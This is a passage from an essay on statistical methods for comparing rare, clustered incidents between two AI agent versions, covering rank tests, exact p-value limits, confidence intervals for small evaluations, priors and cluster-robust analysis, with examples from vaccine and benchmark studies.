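The two-part test is strongest when rate and severity differ in opposite directions, because squaring removes the signs and the differences can't cancel. Wagner and colleagues compared bacteria in water from two Mexican sinkholes. One kind was absent from 38% of samples at the first site and 14% at the second, but when present it was more abundant at the first. The t-test gave a p-value of 0.27, the Mann–Whitney test 0.44 and the two-part test less than 0.01. That result is useful to a biologist looking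 for any difference, but less useful to a company choosing between two agents, because a significant X² doesn't indicate which agent is safer. When one agent fails more often but more mildly, it may be impossible to say which is safer without deciding how to weigh frequency against severity.

### How the tests perform in simulations

Wei and colleagues included the trimmed test in the zero-inflated simulations described earlier. In the Cauchy setting, the trimmed test had 55.5% power, compared with 26.2% for the plain rank test and 4.8% for the t-test. This gain from trimming is about what the efficiency formula predicts, since the trimmed test should be 2.8 times as efficient as the plain rank test when half the values are zero and the groups differ only in severity. With log-normal data, trimming raised power only from 8.2% to 13.8%, and with a sample of 50 the gain disappeared.

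These settings favour trimming because the two groups had equal shares of zeros. They also have a much higher share of positive values than data on rare failures would. A sample of 200 with half its values positive contains 100 positive values, and an agent that fails in 1% of runs would need 10,000 runs to produce 100 incidents.

Their email experiment is closer in one respect, since only about 1% of recipients generated any value. The new system raised total value by 0.94%, and the trimmed rank test found a difference. But detecting such a small lift requires an enormous number of conversions. If the lift came entirely from more people converting, a p-value of 0.001 would take roughly 250,000 conversions in each group. We also can't tell from the experiment what trimming contributed, because Wei and colleagues give no p-value for the plain rank test.

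*Burden‐of‐illness vaccine efficacy* (Callegaro, Curran and Matthews, 2020) provides a broader comparison, using simulated trials of a shingles vaccine with 858 people in each group. In the placebo group, 15% fell ill, and the severity of illness was normally distributed with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The vaccine reduced the rate of illness, its severity or both. The table shows how often each test detected the effect in 10,000 simulated trials per setting.

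| Effect of the vaccine | Count of illnesses | t-test with zeros included | Chop-lump, ranks | Severity among the ill only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| 30% fewer illnesses, same severity | 80% | 75% | 68% | 2% |
| Same number of illnesses, severity lower by 0.8 | 3% | 34% | 60% | 99% |
| 15% fewer illnesses, severity lower by 0.4 | 27% | 50% | 59% | 53% |

The best test depends on what the vaccine changes. Counting how many people fall ill works best when the vaccine only prevents illness, and comparing severity among the ill works best when it only makes illness milder. The chop-lump test never does very badly, and it is the best test when the vaccine does a little of both. Callegaro and colleagues did not include the plain Mann–Whitney test. The efficiency formula implies that its power in the third setting would be about 6%, which trimming raises to 60%.

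The t-test's performance depends heavily on how far the typical severity lies from zero. With a mean severity of 4.5, random variation in the number of illnesses accounts for almost nine-tenths of the variance of the average score, which makes a change in severity hard to detect. When Callegaro and colleagues halved the mean to 2.25 and kept the same reduction of 0.8, the t-test's power rose from 34% to 66%, above the chop-lump test's 59%. The simulated severities have no heavy tail, so the t-test would probably perform worse on financial losses. The simulation also had nearly 130 illnesses in the placebo group, so it gives little guidance about evaluations with eight incidents.

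### The trouble with comparing only the failures

In the third setting, comparing severity among the ill had 99% power, far more than any test that included healthy people. The formulas show that when incidents are rare and only their severity differs, a Mann–Whitney test on the harmful runs alone also needs about a quarter as much data as the trimmed test, because chance variation in the number of incidents doesn't affect it.

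Comparing severity only among the people who fall ill in a vaccine trial introduces selection bias. Random assignment makes the two groups of volunteers comparable, but not the people who fall ill in each group, because the vaccine may have influenced who falls ill. Likewise, giving two AI agents the same tasks makes their runs comparable but not their failures.

Suppose a company adds a filter to version A that stops every loss below $100 and changes nothing else. The filtered version has four incidents, costing $150, $300, $700 and $9,000. The median loss per incident rises from $120 to $500, and the mean nearly doubles, from $1,295 to $2,538. An analyst who looked only at failures would conclude that the filter made the agent more dangerous, although it made no run worse.

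The opposite mistake is more alarming. If a change to A left its eight incidents as they were and caused eight new ones costing $10 each, the mean loss per incident would fall to about $650 and the median to $15, so failing more often would make the agent seem safer. Callegaro and colleagues give the same warning about a harmful vaccine that causes extra mild infections. The trimmed comparison points in the right direction in both cases, with an index of 0.625 against the version that causes more harm. The two-part test is still partly affected because W has the same bias, so a large W alone shouldn't count as evidence that one system's failures are milder.

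Follmann and colleagues explain the bias by sorting volunteers into four types according to what would happen to them with and without the vaccine. Some would be infected either way, some in neither case, some only without the vaccine and some only with it. Similarly, an AI task might lead to an incident with both versions, with neither, only with A or only with B. A fair comparison of severity would use only the tasks that fail with both. But each version's observed incidents also include tasks that fail only with that version, and nobody can identify those tasks from a single run of each version.

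One response is to estimate how large the bias could be. Follmann and colleagues describe a method by Hudgens, Hoering and Self that assumes the vaccine never causes an infection. Any surplus infections in the placebo group are then ones the vaccine would have prevented. The method assumes these were the most severe, removes them, and compares the remaining placebo infections with those in the vaccine group.

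In the running example, this means assuming that B prevents some of A's failures and causes none of its own. A has six more incidents than B, so the analyst removes A's six largest losses. That leaves $20 and $40 for A against $50 and $200 for B, and B's failures look worse. If B had prevented the six smallest losses, A would be left with $700 and $9,000, and its failures would look much worse than B's. The evaluation provides no evidence about which six failures B prevented.

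## What can be concluded from a handful of incidents

A few incidents can be divided between two systems in only a few ways, and each division would occur fairly often by chance alone. This limits how strong the evidence can be, whichever test an analyst chooses.

### The smallest possible p-value

As we saw with three runs per group, an exact Mann–Whitney test can't give a two-sided p-value below 2 divided by the number of ways to assign the ranks. The table shows this lower limit for comparing the severity of A's and B's incidents.

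| Incidents in each version | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 8 and 2 | 45 | 0.044 |
| 8 and 1 | 9 | 0.22 |

Counts have a similar floor. If two identical versions have the same number of runs, each incident is equally likely to occur in either. All k incidents then fall on one side with probability 2 × (½)^k, which is 0.0625 for five incidents and 0.031 for six. With five or fewer incidents in total, even the most lopsided split is not significant at the 5% level. (If several incidents share a cause, the number of clusters sets the floor instead.)

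Some tests give lower p-values. For a 5–0 split in groups of 500, the normal approximation gives 0.025. Barnard's exact test, which allows for the fact that the evaluation could have produced a different number of incidents, gives a value under 0.03. Barnard's test is valid because its type I error rate stays below 5% across all evaluations, including the many with too few incidents for it to reject the null hypothesis. But when two identical versions produce five incidents in total, one evaluation in 16 has a 5–0 split, and the test gives a false positive each time.

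Random reassignment also limits how small a p-value can be. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, gives the smallest p-value after m random reassignments as 1/(m + 1), or 0.001 for 999 reassignments. The library lists every possible reassignment when a paired comparison has 12 items or fewer.

### Fisher's exact test and the conditional binomial test

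Fisher's exact test takes the total number of incidents as given. In the running example, ten of the 1,000 runs were harmful. If the versions are identical, the probability that exactly k of those ten belong to A is

C(500, k) × C(500, 10 − k) / C(1000, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This gives 0.0434 for eight incidents, 0.0095 for nine and 0.0009 for ten. The sum is 0.054, and doubling it to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.108.

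The permutation version of the Mann–Whitney test gave a p-value of 0.059 because it uses severity to break ties between equal splits, and with so few incidents those ties matter. An 8–2 split can have a p-value from 0.023 to 0.108, depending on the order of the ten losses. If B's $200 incident had cost $80, the p-value would have been 0.044. I would not want a decision about releasing an AI agent to depend on a $120 difference in one incident.

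Fisher's test is conservative. With ten incidents, only a 9–1 or 10–0 split is significant at the 5% level, and identical versions produce one of those about 2% of the time. Exact tests don't always lose much power. *Statistical design and analysis of controlled human malaria infection trials* (Tian, Janes and Kublin, 2024) simulated trials with 16 to 40 volunteers and found that permutation tests were only slightly less powerful than approximate ones. But such trials infect every unprotected volunteer, so a trial of 28 people has more events than the running example has in 1,000 runs.

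The conditional binomial test uses the same idea but needs only each version's exposure, such as its number of runs, hours of use or miles driven. If the versions are equally safe, each incident belongs to A with probability

n_A / (n_A + n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the exposures. With equal exposure, the test treats the ten incidents as ten coin tosses, and the p-value for eight or more on one side is 0.109.

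The conditional binomial test is especially useful when one version has had far more testing. In the earlier example of an old version with 5,000 runs and a new one with 50, the t-test gave a p-value of practically zero whenever the new version had no losses. If the old version had 100 incidents, a 2% failure rate, the conditional binomial test gives a one-sided p-value of (5,000/5,050)^100, or 0.37, so 50 runs without an incident are little evidence that the new version is better.

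### When there are no incidents

An evaluation with no incidents still limits how high the failure rate could be. If the true rate is p, the probability of no incidents in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability is 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If no incidents occur in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no incidents in 500 runs, the limit is about 0.6%. Showing that a rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without an incident, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. One incident raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

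Standard confidence intervals fail badly when every observed difference is zero. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Scoring What Matters*, which compares successive versions of a language model by the scores their responses receive. The sample variance is also zero, so the interval based on the t-distribution shrinks to the single point zero. The bootstrap interval does the same, because resampling zeros produces only zeros. Zhang and colleagues add that such an interval is still correct if the true difference happens to be zero. However, its width contains no information about the uncertainty.

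Their alternative multiplies an upper limit on the rate by a known maximum. Scores run from 1 to 10, so two responses can differ by at most 9 points. If two versions give identical responses in all 64 draws for a prompt, a two-sided 95% interval puts the average difference at no more than 9 × (1 − 0.025^(1/64)), or about 0.5. Lowering that limit to 0.05 would take 663 identical draws. The same calculation gives the $60 per run mentioned earlier for 500 clean runs and a $10,000 cap on losses.

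### Confidence intervals for small evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often common intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 evaluations for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies, contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time. On a real benchmark of 20 questions, some of the normal intervals extended past 100% and others had zero width.

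Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The first, the Wilson interval, contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p instead of the observed rate. It therefore has a nonzero width even when there are no incidents. The second, a Bayesian credible interval, has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the data and a prior distribution that describes how plausible each rate was beforehand. Their prior is uniform, so it treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After k incidents in n runs, the updated distribution is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), as if the tester had seen one extra incident and one extra harmless run.

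The next table applies these methods to 500 runs.

| 95% interval for the incident rate | No incidents | 2 incidents (version B) | 8 incidents (version A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.15% to 0.95% | 0.50% to 2.70% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.76% | 0.11% to 1.45% | 0.81% to 3.13% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 0% to 0.74% | 0.05% to 1.44% | 0.69% to 3.13% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.01% to 0.73% | 0.12% to 1.43% | 0.82% to 3.12% |

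The last three methods give nearly the same intervals, so choosing among them matters much less than avoiding the first. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide in practice, but Clopper–Pearson is the only one of the four methods that guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate.

The paper's simulations probably understate the problem for rare failures, because most of the success rates they drew were far from 0 and 1. If a version's true incident rate is 1%, the 95% normal interval from 500 runs contains it only 87% of the time, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval. So the "few hundred" data points in the paper's full title are not a safe minimum when incidents are rare.

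Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found the same pattern at more extreme true success rates, up to 95%. At high rates and sample sizes below 50, the normal interval's coverage was often under 90% and sometimes 60% or less. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before running the bootstrap brought its coverage to 95% or above. A uniform prior in effect makes the same addition to the data.

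### How many incidents a comparison needs

Suppose B's failure rate is half of A's and both have the same number of runs. Two-thirds of all incidents will then belong to A, on average, so detecting the improvement is like distinguishing a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time from a fair one. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of incidents required is

k = [(1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(⅔ × ⅓)) / (⅔ − ½)]²

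Rounded up, the company needs 69 incidents in total, about 46 from version A and 23 from version B. If the incident rates are 1% and 0.5%, one run of each version produces 0.015 incidents on average between them, so the company needs about 4,600 runs per version.

| True incident rates | Incidents needed in total | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.75% | 383 | 22,000 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 69 | 4,600 |
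| 0.1% and 0.05% | 69 | 46,000 |
| 1% and 0.25% | 20 | 1,600 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 9 | 820 |

The required number of incidents depends only on the ratio of the rates, while the number of runs also depends on how rare the incidents are. These figures come from a normal approximation and are slightly too low for an exact test, which needs about 75 incidents to detect a halved rate.

The evaluation in the running example is too small to reliably detect even a large difference. If the true failure rates were 1.6% and 0.4%, Fisher's test would detect the difference in only about 36% of such evaluations. A p-value of 0.108 is therefore unsurprising even if B really fails a quarter as often as A.

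Significant results from small studies can exaggerate the difference between two versions. With ten incidents, only a split of at least 9–1 is significant, which suggests that one version fails at least nine times as often as the other. If the true ratio is two, every significant result will overstate it more than fourfold.

### A trial with nine completions

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these problems. The study tested whether AI models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus. It randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone, for 39 sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

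Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. A one-sided Fisher test of whether AI helps gave a p-value of 0.759. With only nine successes in total, at least eight would have had to be in the AI group for a significant result. The estimated ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI access cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

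Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given the trial 90% power. A separate survey of experts and forecasters also predicted rates that were too high, 12% and 27%. At the success rate seen in the internet group, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise from 6% to 12% with 80% power would take roughly 300 people per group. The team registered a two-proportion z-test but replaced it with Fisher's test because there were too few completions for the normal approximation. They made the change before they knew who was in which group, so the difference between groups could not have influenced it.

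They then fitted a Bayesian model to all five laboratory tasks together, including two outside the core sequence. It estimated the ratio for the core sequence at 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI access helped. The estimate moved from below 1 to above it because the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the model assumes that the effects on different tasks are related. When they analyzed how far people progressed within each task, the probabilities that AI access helped ranged from 81% to 96%.

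I think the pooled estimate is more informative than the comparison of four completions with five, but it measures a somewhat different quantity. Hong and colleagues chose the statistical model after seeing the data, and if AI helps with easy steps but not with the hardest one, success on the easy steps is weak evidence about completing the whole sequence. The trial also tested AI models from mid-2025, so it can't rule out a larger effect from current ones.

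### What a prior adds and what it costs

A Bayesian analysis can use information from outside the evaluation through its prior. Unlike a p-value, it also gives the probability that A's true incident rate is higher than B's, which is what most people want to know. In the running example, that probability is 97% with uniform priors.

Altham (1969), cited by Bowyer and colleagues, showed that Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with extremely cautious priors. In the example, these priors amount to adding one imaginary harmless run to A and one imaginary incident to B. The probability that A is worse then falls to 94.6%, and the remaining 5.4% is Fisher's one-sided p-value.

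Even a uniform prior has a noticeable effect when incidents are this rare. It is equivalent to adding one imaginary incident to each version, which changes the counts from 8 and 2 to 9 and 3 and lowers the ratio from four to three. The exact 95% interval for the ratio of the incident rates runs from 0.8 to 39, while the Bayesian interval runs from 0.9 to 16.

An informative prior can change the estimates more, and can make them better or worse. If earlier versions of the agent failed in about 1% of runs, the company might give each new version a prior equivalent to five incidents in 500 runs. The probability that A is worse then falls to 92%, and the estimated rates move from 1.6% and 0.4% to 1.3% and 0.7%. This is sensible if the new versions resemble the old ones, since extreme results from small samples are often partly due to chance.

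But suppose the company is confident that B is very safe and uses a prior equivalent to one incident in 5,000 runs. After two incidents in 500 runs, its estimate of B's rate would be 3 in 5,500, or 0.05%, about a seventh of the observed rate. The prior would have hidden what may be a serious regression. The company can catch this by checking how probable the data were under the prior. Two or more incidents in 500 runs had a probability of less than 1%, so the company should first suspect that the prior is wrong.

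Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors partly for this reason. They point out that an informative prior gives the best intervals only if it matches the truth, which testers rarely know. A company evaluating its own product also has an interest in choosing a favourable prior. A regulator could reasonably require the company to fix its prior before the evaluation and publish the raw counts, so that others can repeat the calculation with a more sceptical prior.

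## When incidents come in clusters

So far we have assumed that the runs of each version are independent, but in the running example they are not. Six of version A's eight harmful runs came from a single scenario, and the other two came from one scenario each. B's two harmful runs came from two further scenarios. If we leave out the scenario with six harmful runs, A and B have two incidents each, so all the evidence that A is worse comes from that one scenario.

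A cluster is a set of runs or incidents that share a cause, such as a scenario, a bug or an attacker. Rank tests don't protect against clustering. They limit how much a single run can add to the comparison, but six harmful runs with the same cause still add six times as much as one. In the Mann–Whitney test, each of A's incidents adds about 250 to U, so the six from the worst scenario account for 1,500 of the 1,501 points by which U exceeded its expected value. The test treats these six as separate pieces of evidence when computing the p-value of 0.056.

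### The design effect

Suppose a cluster contains m runs, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so

variance of the total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the runs were independent, the variance would be mσ². The factor in brackets, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. When all the clusters have the same size, it also multiplies the variance of the overall mean. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

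Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error that doesn't require an estimate of ρ. For a failure rate, it is

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ (harmful runs in a cluster − expected number)²]

where the sum runs over clusters. At A's overall rate of 1.6%, we would expect 0.16 harmful runs in each scenario. The worst scenario exceeds this by 5.84, the other two affected scenarios exceed it by 0.84 each, and the remaining 47 fall short by 0.16. The squares add up to 36.7, so the standard error is √36.7/500, or 0.012. The usual formula gives 0.0056. The variance is therefore 4.7 times as large as it would be for independent runs, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.41, and A's 500 runs are worth about 107 independent ones. B's standard error hardly changes, because no scenario produced more than one of its incidents.

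The correlation here means that if we pick one of A's harmful runs and then another run of A in the same scenario, the second is also harmful 42% of the time, compared with 1.6% for A's runs in general.

Repeating the same scenarios soon adds little information. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters divided by ρ, which is about 123 for A. Running A a million times in these 50 scenarios would reveal little more about its overall failure rate than the first 500 runs did. Running it once in each of 500 scenarios would give an effective sample size of 500. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an extreme case in which the 17,942 rows of a medical triage system's test set were built from only nine distinct sentences. Even if ρ were as low as 0.1, the effective sample size would be at most 90. Bayizere's software counts distinct sentences and gives no verdict on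 that set.

The next table shows the error rates of tests that ignore clustering, assuming large samples and shared causes that affect each version separately. The rates are the same for rank tests and t-tests.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect, 10 runs per cluster | Type I error rate | Design effect, 100 runs per cluster | Type I error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 1.09 | 6% | 1.99 | 16% |
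| 0.1 | 1.9 | 16% | 10.9 | 55% |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 36% | 40.6 | 76% |

If the same scenarios are difficult for both versions, comparing A and B within each scenario cancels some of this variation, and Miller recommends doing so whenever possible. This doesn't help in the running example because B never failed in a scenario where A did. The difference in failure rates is 0.012, with a clustered standard error of 0.0125, so z falls from 1.91 to 0.96 and the p-value rises from 0.056 to 0.34.

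### Flipping the labels within scenarios

Even 0.34 relies on a normal approximation, and one scenario accounts for 88% of the variance. A permutation test avoids the approximation. If A and B are interchangeable, the ten runs labelled A in each scenario could just as well have been the ten labelled B. The analyst therefore either swaps the labels of all 20 runs in a scenario or leaves them all unchanged, and recalculates the difference in incidents.

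Only the five affected scenarios matter. Their differences (A's incidents minus B's) are 6, 1, 1, −1 and −1, which sum to 6. Of the 32 possible combinations of sign flips, 22 give a total of at least 6 or at most −6, so the p-value is 0.69. Using ranks instead of counts would break some ties, but the p-value could not fall below 0.375, no matter which losses came from which scenario. Even if A had done worse in all five, the p-value would have been 2/32, or 0.0625, the same minimum as for five independent incidents.

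The right p-value depends on what the scenarios represent. If they are a sample of the situations the agent will meet, the company needs to know whether A would also do worse in other scenarios. Flipping whole scenarios is then appropriate, and the p-value is 0.69. If the 50 scenarios are the agent's complete list of duties, there are no others to generalise to. The analyst can then shuffle individual runs within each scenario, provided that repeated runs of the same scenario are independent. That gives a p-value of 0.08.

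In the worst scenario, A failed in six runs out of ten and B in none (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.011). Singling out the scenario with the most incidents across both versions is fair, because that total doesn't depend on which version caused them. The result is good evidence that A has a fault that B lacks, and the company should find it. But there is almost no evidence that A fails in more kinds of situation than B.

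This reasoning fails if something outside the agent linked the six runs, such as a broken test server during A's session. The ten runs would then count as one observation. Fisher's test can't distinguish a broken server from a fault in the agent, so someone has to read the logs.

### Rank tests for clustered data

Jiang, He and colleagues (2017), in *Wilcoxon Rank-Based Tests for Clustered Data with R Package clusrank*, review two main ways to adapt the Mann–Whitney test to clusters. Rosner, Glynn and Lee published the older one in 2003. It ranks all the observations together as usual, adds up the ranks in each cluster, and then treats each cluster's total as a single observation. If all clusters have the same size and each belongs entirely to A or B, the variance of A's rank sum is

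[k_A k_B / (K(K − 1))] × Σ (R_i − R̄)²

where k_A and k_B are the numbers of clusters in each group, K is their total, R_i is the rank total of cluster i and R̄ is the average of these totals. With one untied observation per cluster, this reduces to the ordinary Mann–Whitney variance. With several correlated observations per cluster, high ranks occur together, the totals spread out and the variance grows.

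We can apply the formula to the running example by treating each version's ten runs in a scenario as a cluster, which gives 100 clusters and ignores the pairing. The resulting z is 0.96, the same as with the clustered standard error. The test also has an exact version that reassigns whole clusters. It gives a p-value of 0.68 when applied to the counts of harmful runs, twice the 0.34 from the normal approximation.

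The test compares clusters only with others of the same size. If A has a cluster of seven incidents and B has none of that size, those seven incidents don't affect the result. The test also assumes that observations are equally correlated in both groups.

Datta and Satten's 2005 test picks one observation at random from each cluster. These observations are independent, so the ordinary Mann–Whitney statistic applies. A single pick would waste most of the data, so the test uses a formula to average the statistic over all possible picks. In the running example, picking one run per scenario would yield an average of 0.8 harmful runs for A and 0.2 for B.

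This test allows any pattern of correlation within clusters, and the pattern can differ between A and B. But Jiang and colleagues warn that it doesn't work when every cluster contains exactly one observation from each group. The company's design is similarly balanced, with ten runs of each version in every scenario, so a paired test such as label flipping is safer.

Jiang and colleagues' simulations show that power can fall sharply when the same number of observations comes in fewer, larger clusters. They compared two groups of 100 log-normal observations with a within-cluster correlation of 0.5. The Rosner–Glynn–Lee test detected a given shift 90% of the time when the observations came in 50 clusters of two, but only 64% of the time when they came in 20 clusters of five. This is close to what the design effect predicts. It rises from 1.5 to 3, which halves the effective sample size and should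 reduce the power to about 62%.

The Datta–Satten and Rosner–Glynn–Lee tests had almost the same power when clusters were equal in size. Jiang and colleagues also made the sizes vary by deleting half the observations at random from clusters of ten. With 20 of these clusters per group, the Datta–Satten test detected the shift in 63% of samples and the Rosner–Glynn–Lee test in 53%.

### When cluster size carries information

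Suppose agent A has one bug that causes six incidents of $500 each and two other bugs that each cause one $20 incident. Agent B has two bugs, which cause one incident each, costing $50 and $200. If we pick one incident at random from each agent, A's is worse 75% of the time. But if we first pick one bug at random from each agent and then one of its incidents, A's is worse only 33% of the time. Which agent looks worse on the probabilistic index therefore depends on whether we give equal weight to incidents or to bugs.

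Statisticians call cluster size informative when it is related to the outcomes. It is informative here because the worst bug also causes the most incidents. Liu and Harrar (2022), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Effects for Clustered Data*, construct a similar reversal, in which larger clusters have higher values in one group and lower values in the other. With clusters of two and seven observations, the index is 0.75 if every cluster has equal weight and 0.40 if every observation does. The two versions of the index always agree when cluster size is uninformative.

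The Datta–Satten test gives every cluster equal weight, so it compares typical bugs. This is useful to an engineer who wants to know how serious the next bug is likely to be. Weighting incidents equally is better for a company that has to pay for the damage, because a bug that causes six incidents costs six times as much as a bug that causes one. The company still needs a standard error that treats the six incidents as one cluster. Neither weighting is entirely satisfactory for incident databases, because the number of recorded incidents per bug also depends on press attention.

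In a controlled evaluation, the testers can avoid this choice. They decide how many times to run each scenario, so cluster size doesn't depend on how many runs cause harm. Cluster size becomes informative only if the analyst discards the harmless runs.

Jiang and colleagues give a medical example in which the choice of test matters. They compared the severity of an eye disease in people with and without a rare gene variant, using 224 eyes from 121 patients. The Rosner–Glynn–Lee test gave a p-value of 0.065, and the Datta–Satten test gave 0.006. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the tests' different assumptions. Informative cluster size may be part of the reason, because the analysis left out eyes with one advanced form of the disease, so the number of eyes per patient depended partly on how ill the patient was.

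### How many clusters are enough

The clustered standard error is a sandwich estimator, meaning that it measures how much the clusters vary instead of assuming a correlation. Generalised estimating equations (GEEs), a common form of regression for clustered data, use the same idea. Sandwich estimators become accurate as the number of clusters grows, regardless of how many observations each cluster contains.

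In *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* (2016), Kahan, Forbes and colleagues simulated medical trials that assigned whole clusters of patients to a treatment with no effect. In trials with six clusters, GEEs gave a significant result 18.5% of the time at the 5% level. We can reproduce this figure by hand. With three clusters per group, the sandwich formula divides the squared deviations by three instead of two, which makes the variance a third too small. The test then uses a cutoff of 1.96, but a variance estimated from so few clusters requires 2.78. Correcting only the variance would still leave an error rate of 12%.

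| Method | Clusters in the simulation | Type I error rate at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| GEE, uncorrected (Kahan and colleagues) | 6 in total | 18.5% |
| GEE, uncorrected | 70 in total | 5.8% to 6.0% |
| Mixed-effects model, uncorrected | 6 in total | 8.4% to 8.6% |
| One summary per cluster | 6 to 100 in total | Below 5.2% |
| Rosner–Glynn–Lee and Datta–Satten (Jiang and colleagues) | 20 or 50 per group | Close to 5% |
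| Datta–Satten, one group's variance five times the other's (Liu and Harrar) | 40 in total | 5.9% to 8.1% |
| Liu and Harrar's test, small-sample version | 40 in total | 4.1% to 5.8% |

A mixed-effects model is a regression that gives each cluster its own random starting level. The Datta–Satten test's higher error rates in the table come from simulations in which the index was exactly 0.5 but the spreads differed. Liu and Harrar point out that the test's null hypothesis is identical distributions, so those rejections are correct unless the analyst concludes from them that one system tends to do worse.

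Newer methods need fewer clusters. Sprünken, Mertens and Konietschke (2024), in *A General Framework for the Multiple Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Dependent Replicates*, developed rank tests that let the analyst choose how to weight the clusters, and tested them with 12, 15 and 20 clusters per group. A version using a large-sample approximation produced too many false positives, but one using the t-distribution kept the false-positive rate within about one percentage point of 5% for two groups, even with very unequal spreads and cluster sizes.

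None of these simulations resembles an AI evaluation in which 99% of runs are harmless. In such an evaluation, the number of clusters with incidents is a better guide to whether there is enough data than the total number of clusters, just as the number of incidents was a better guide than the number of runs when we assumed independence. Only 5 of the 50 scenarios in the running example produced any incidents in either version, although 50 clusters would appear to be enough for almost any method in the table.

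Rare faults also make the estimated design effect unreliable. If one scenario in 50 triggers a fault like A's, 36% of random sets of 50 scenarios will contain no such scenario. In those sets, the estimated design effect would be close to 1, and the company would have no warning that its failures come in clusters.

A Bayesian model can allow for clustering that isn't visible in the data. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small evaluations with grouped questions and found that intervals from clustered standard errors contained the true success rate too rarely. For A, such an interval would run from −0.8% to 4.0%, which includes impossible negative failure rates. Their Bayesian alternative gives each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a distribution whose spread the model estimates. Its intervals had the right coverage at every sample size, but they generated the data from the same model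 and priors, which is the most favourable test possible.

### One number per cluster

The simplest remedy is to reduce each cluster to one number and apply an exact test to those numbers. In the running example, the number for each scenario is the difference between A's and B's incident counts. Flipping the labels, which is an exact test of these differences, gave a p-value of 0.69. The signed-rank test gives 0.75, and the sign test gives 1, since A did worse in three scenarios and B in two.

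Kahan and colleagues found that cluster summaries, analysed with an ordinary regression rather than an exact test, kept the error rate below 5.2% even with six clusters. They also reanalysed a real trial of two blood transfusion policies in 936 patients at six hospitals. Ignoring which hospital each patient was in gave a p-value below 0.001, and uncorrected GEEs and mixed-effects models each gave 0.01. Analysing one mean per hospital gave 0.12. The two corrected regressions gave 0.04 and 0.15, so with six clusters the choice between reasonable methods can decide whether a result is significant.

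The correlation within hospitals was only 0.01, but with 156 patients per hospital it produced a design effect of about 2.6. Of 99 published trials that Kahan and colleagues checked, 64 either did not report allowing for clustering or used a regression with fewer than 40 clusters without reporting a correction.

Cluster summaries can lose power when clusters differ greatly in size, because a mean of two runs counts as much as a mean of 200. Running every scenario the same number of times avoids this loss. The analyst still has to decide what counts as a cluster, preferably before seeing the results. In the running example, if two of the five affected scenarios use the same faulty payment tool, they belong in one cluster, which leaves four affected clusters.

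### Evidence that AI failures cluster

The most direct measurements come from language-model benchmarks, although these concern wrong answers, not harmful ones. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, a design effect of 9.3. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Clustering varies a lot even between tests that look similar, so testers have to measure it each time. Chandrahas's software library includes the calculation and treats repeated answers to the same question as a cluster.

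Incident databases offer weaker evidence. If incidents are independent and arrive at a steady rate, the variance of the monthly counts equals their mean. Counts with a larger variance are called overdispersed. Abraham and colleagues modelled 296 deepfake incidents over 103 months with a negative binomial distribution, which allows for overdispersion. Under their main setting, the count for a month with three expected incidents would have a variance of 16.5 instead of 3. This figure is an assumption rather than a measurement, and they also tried other settings.

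Such bunching can also occur without shared causes, because a changing rate makes counts overdispersed even if every incident is independent. Recorded deepfake incidents, for example, stayed near zero until 2022 and surged in 2023. In the same database, the number of months without an autonomous-vehicle incident was, as we saw, about what independent arrivals would produce.

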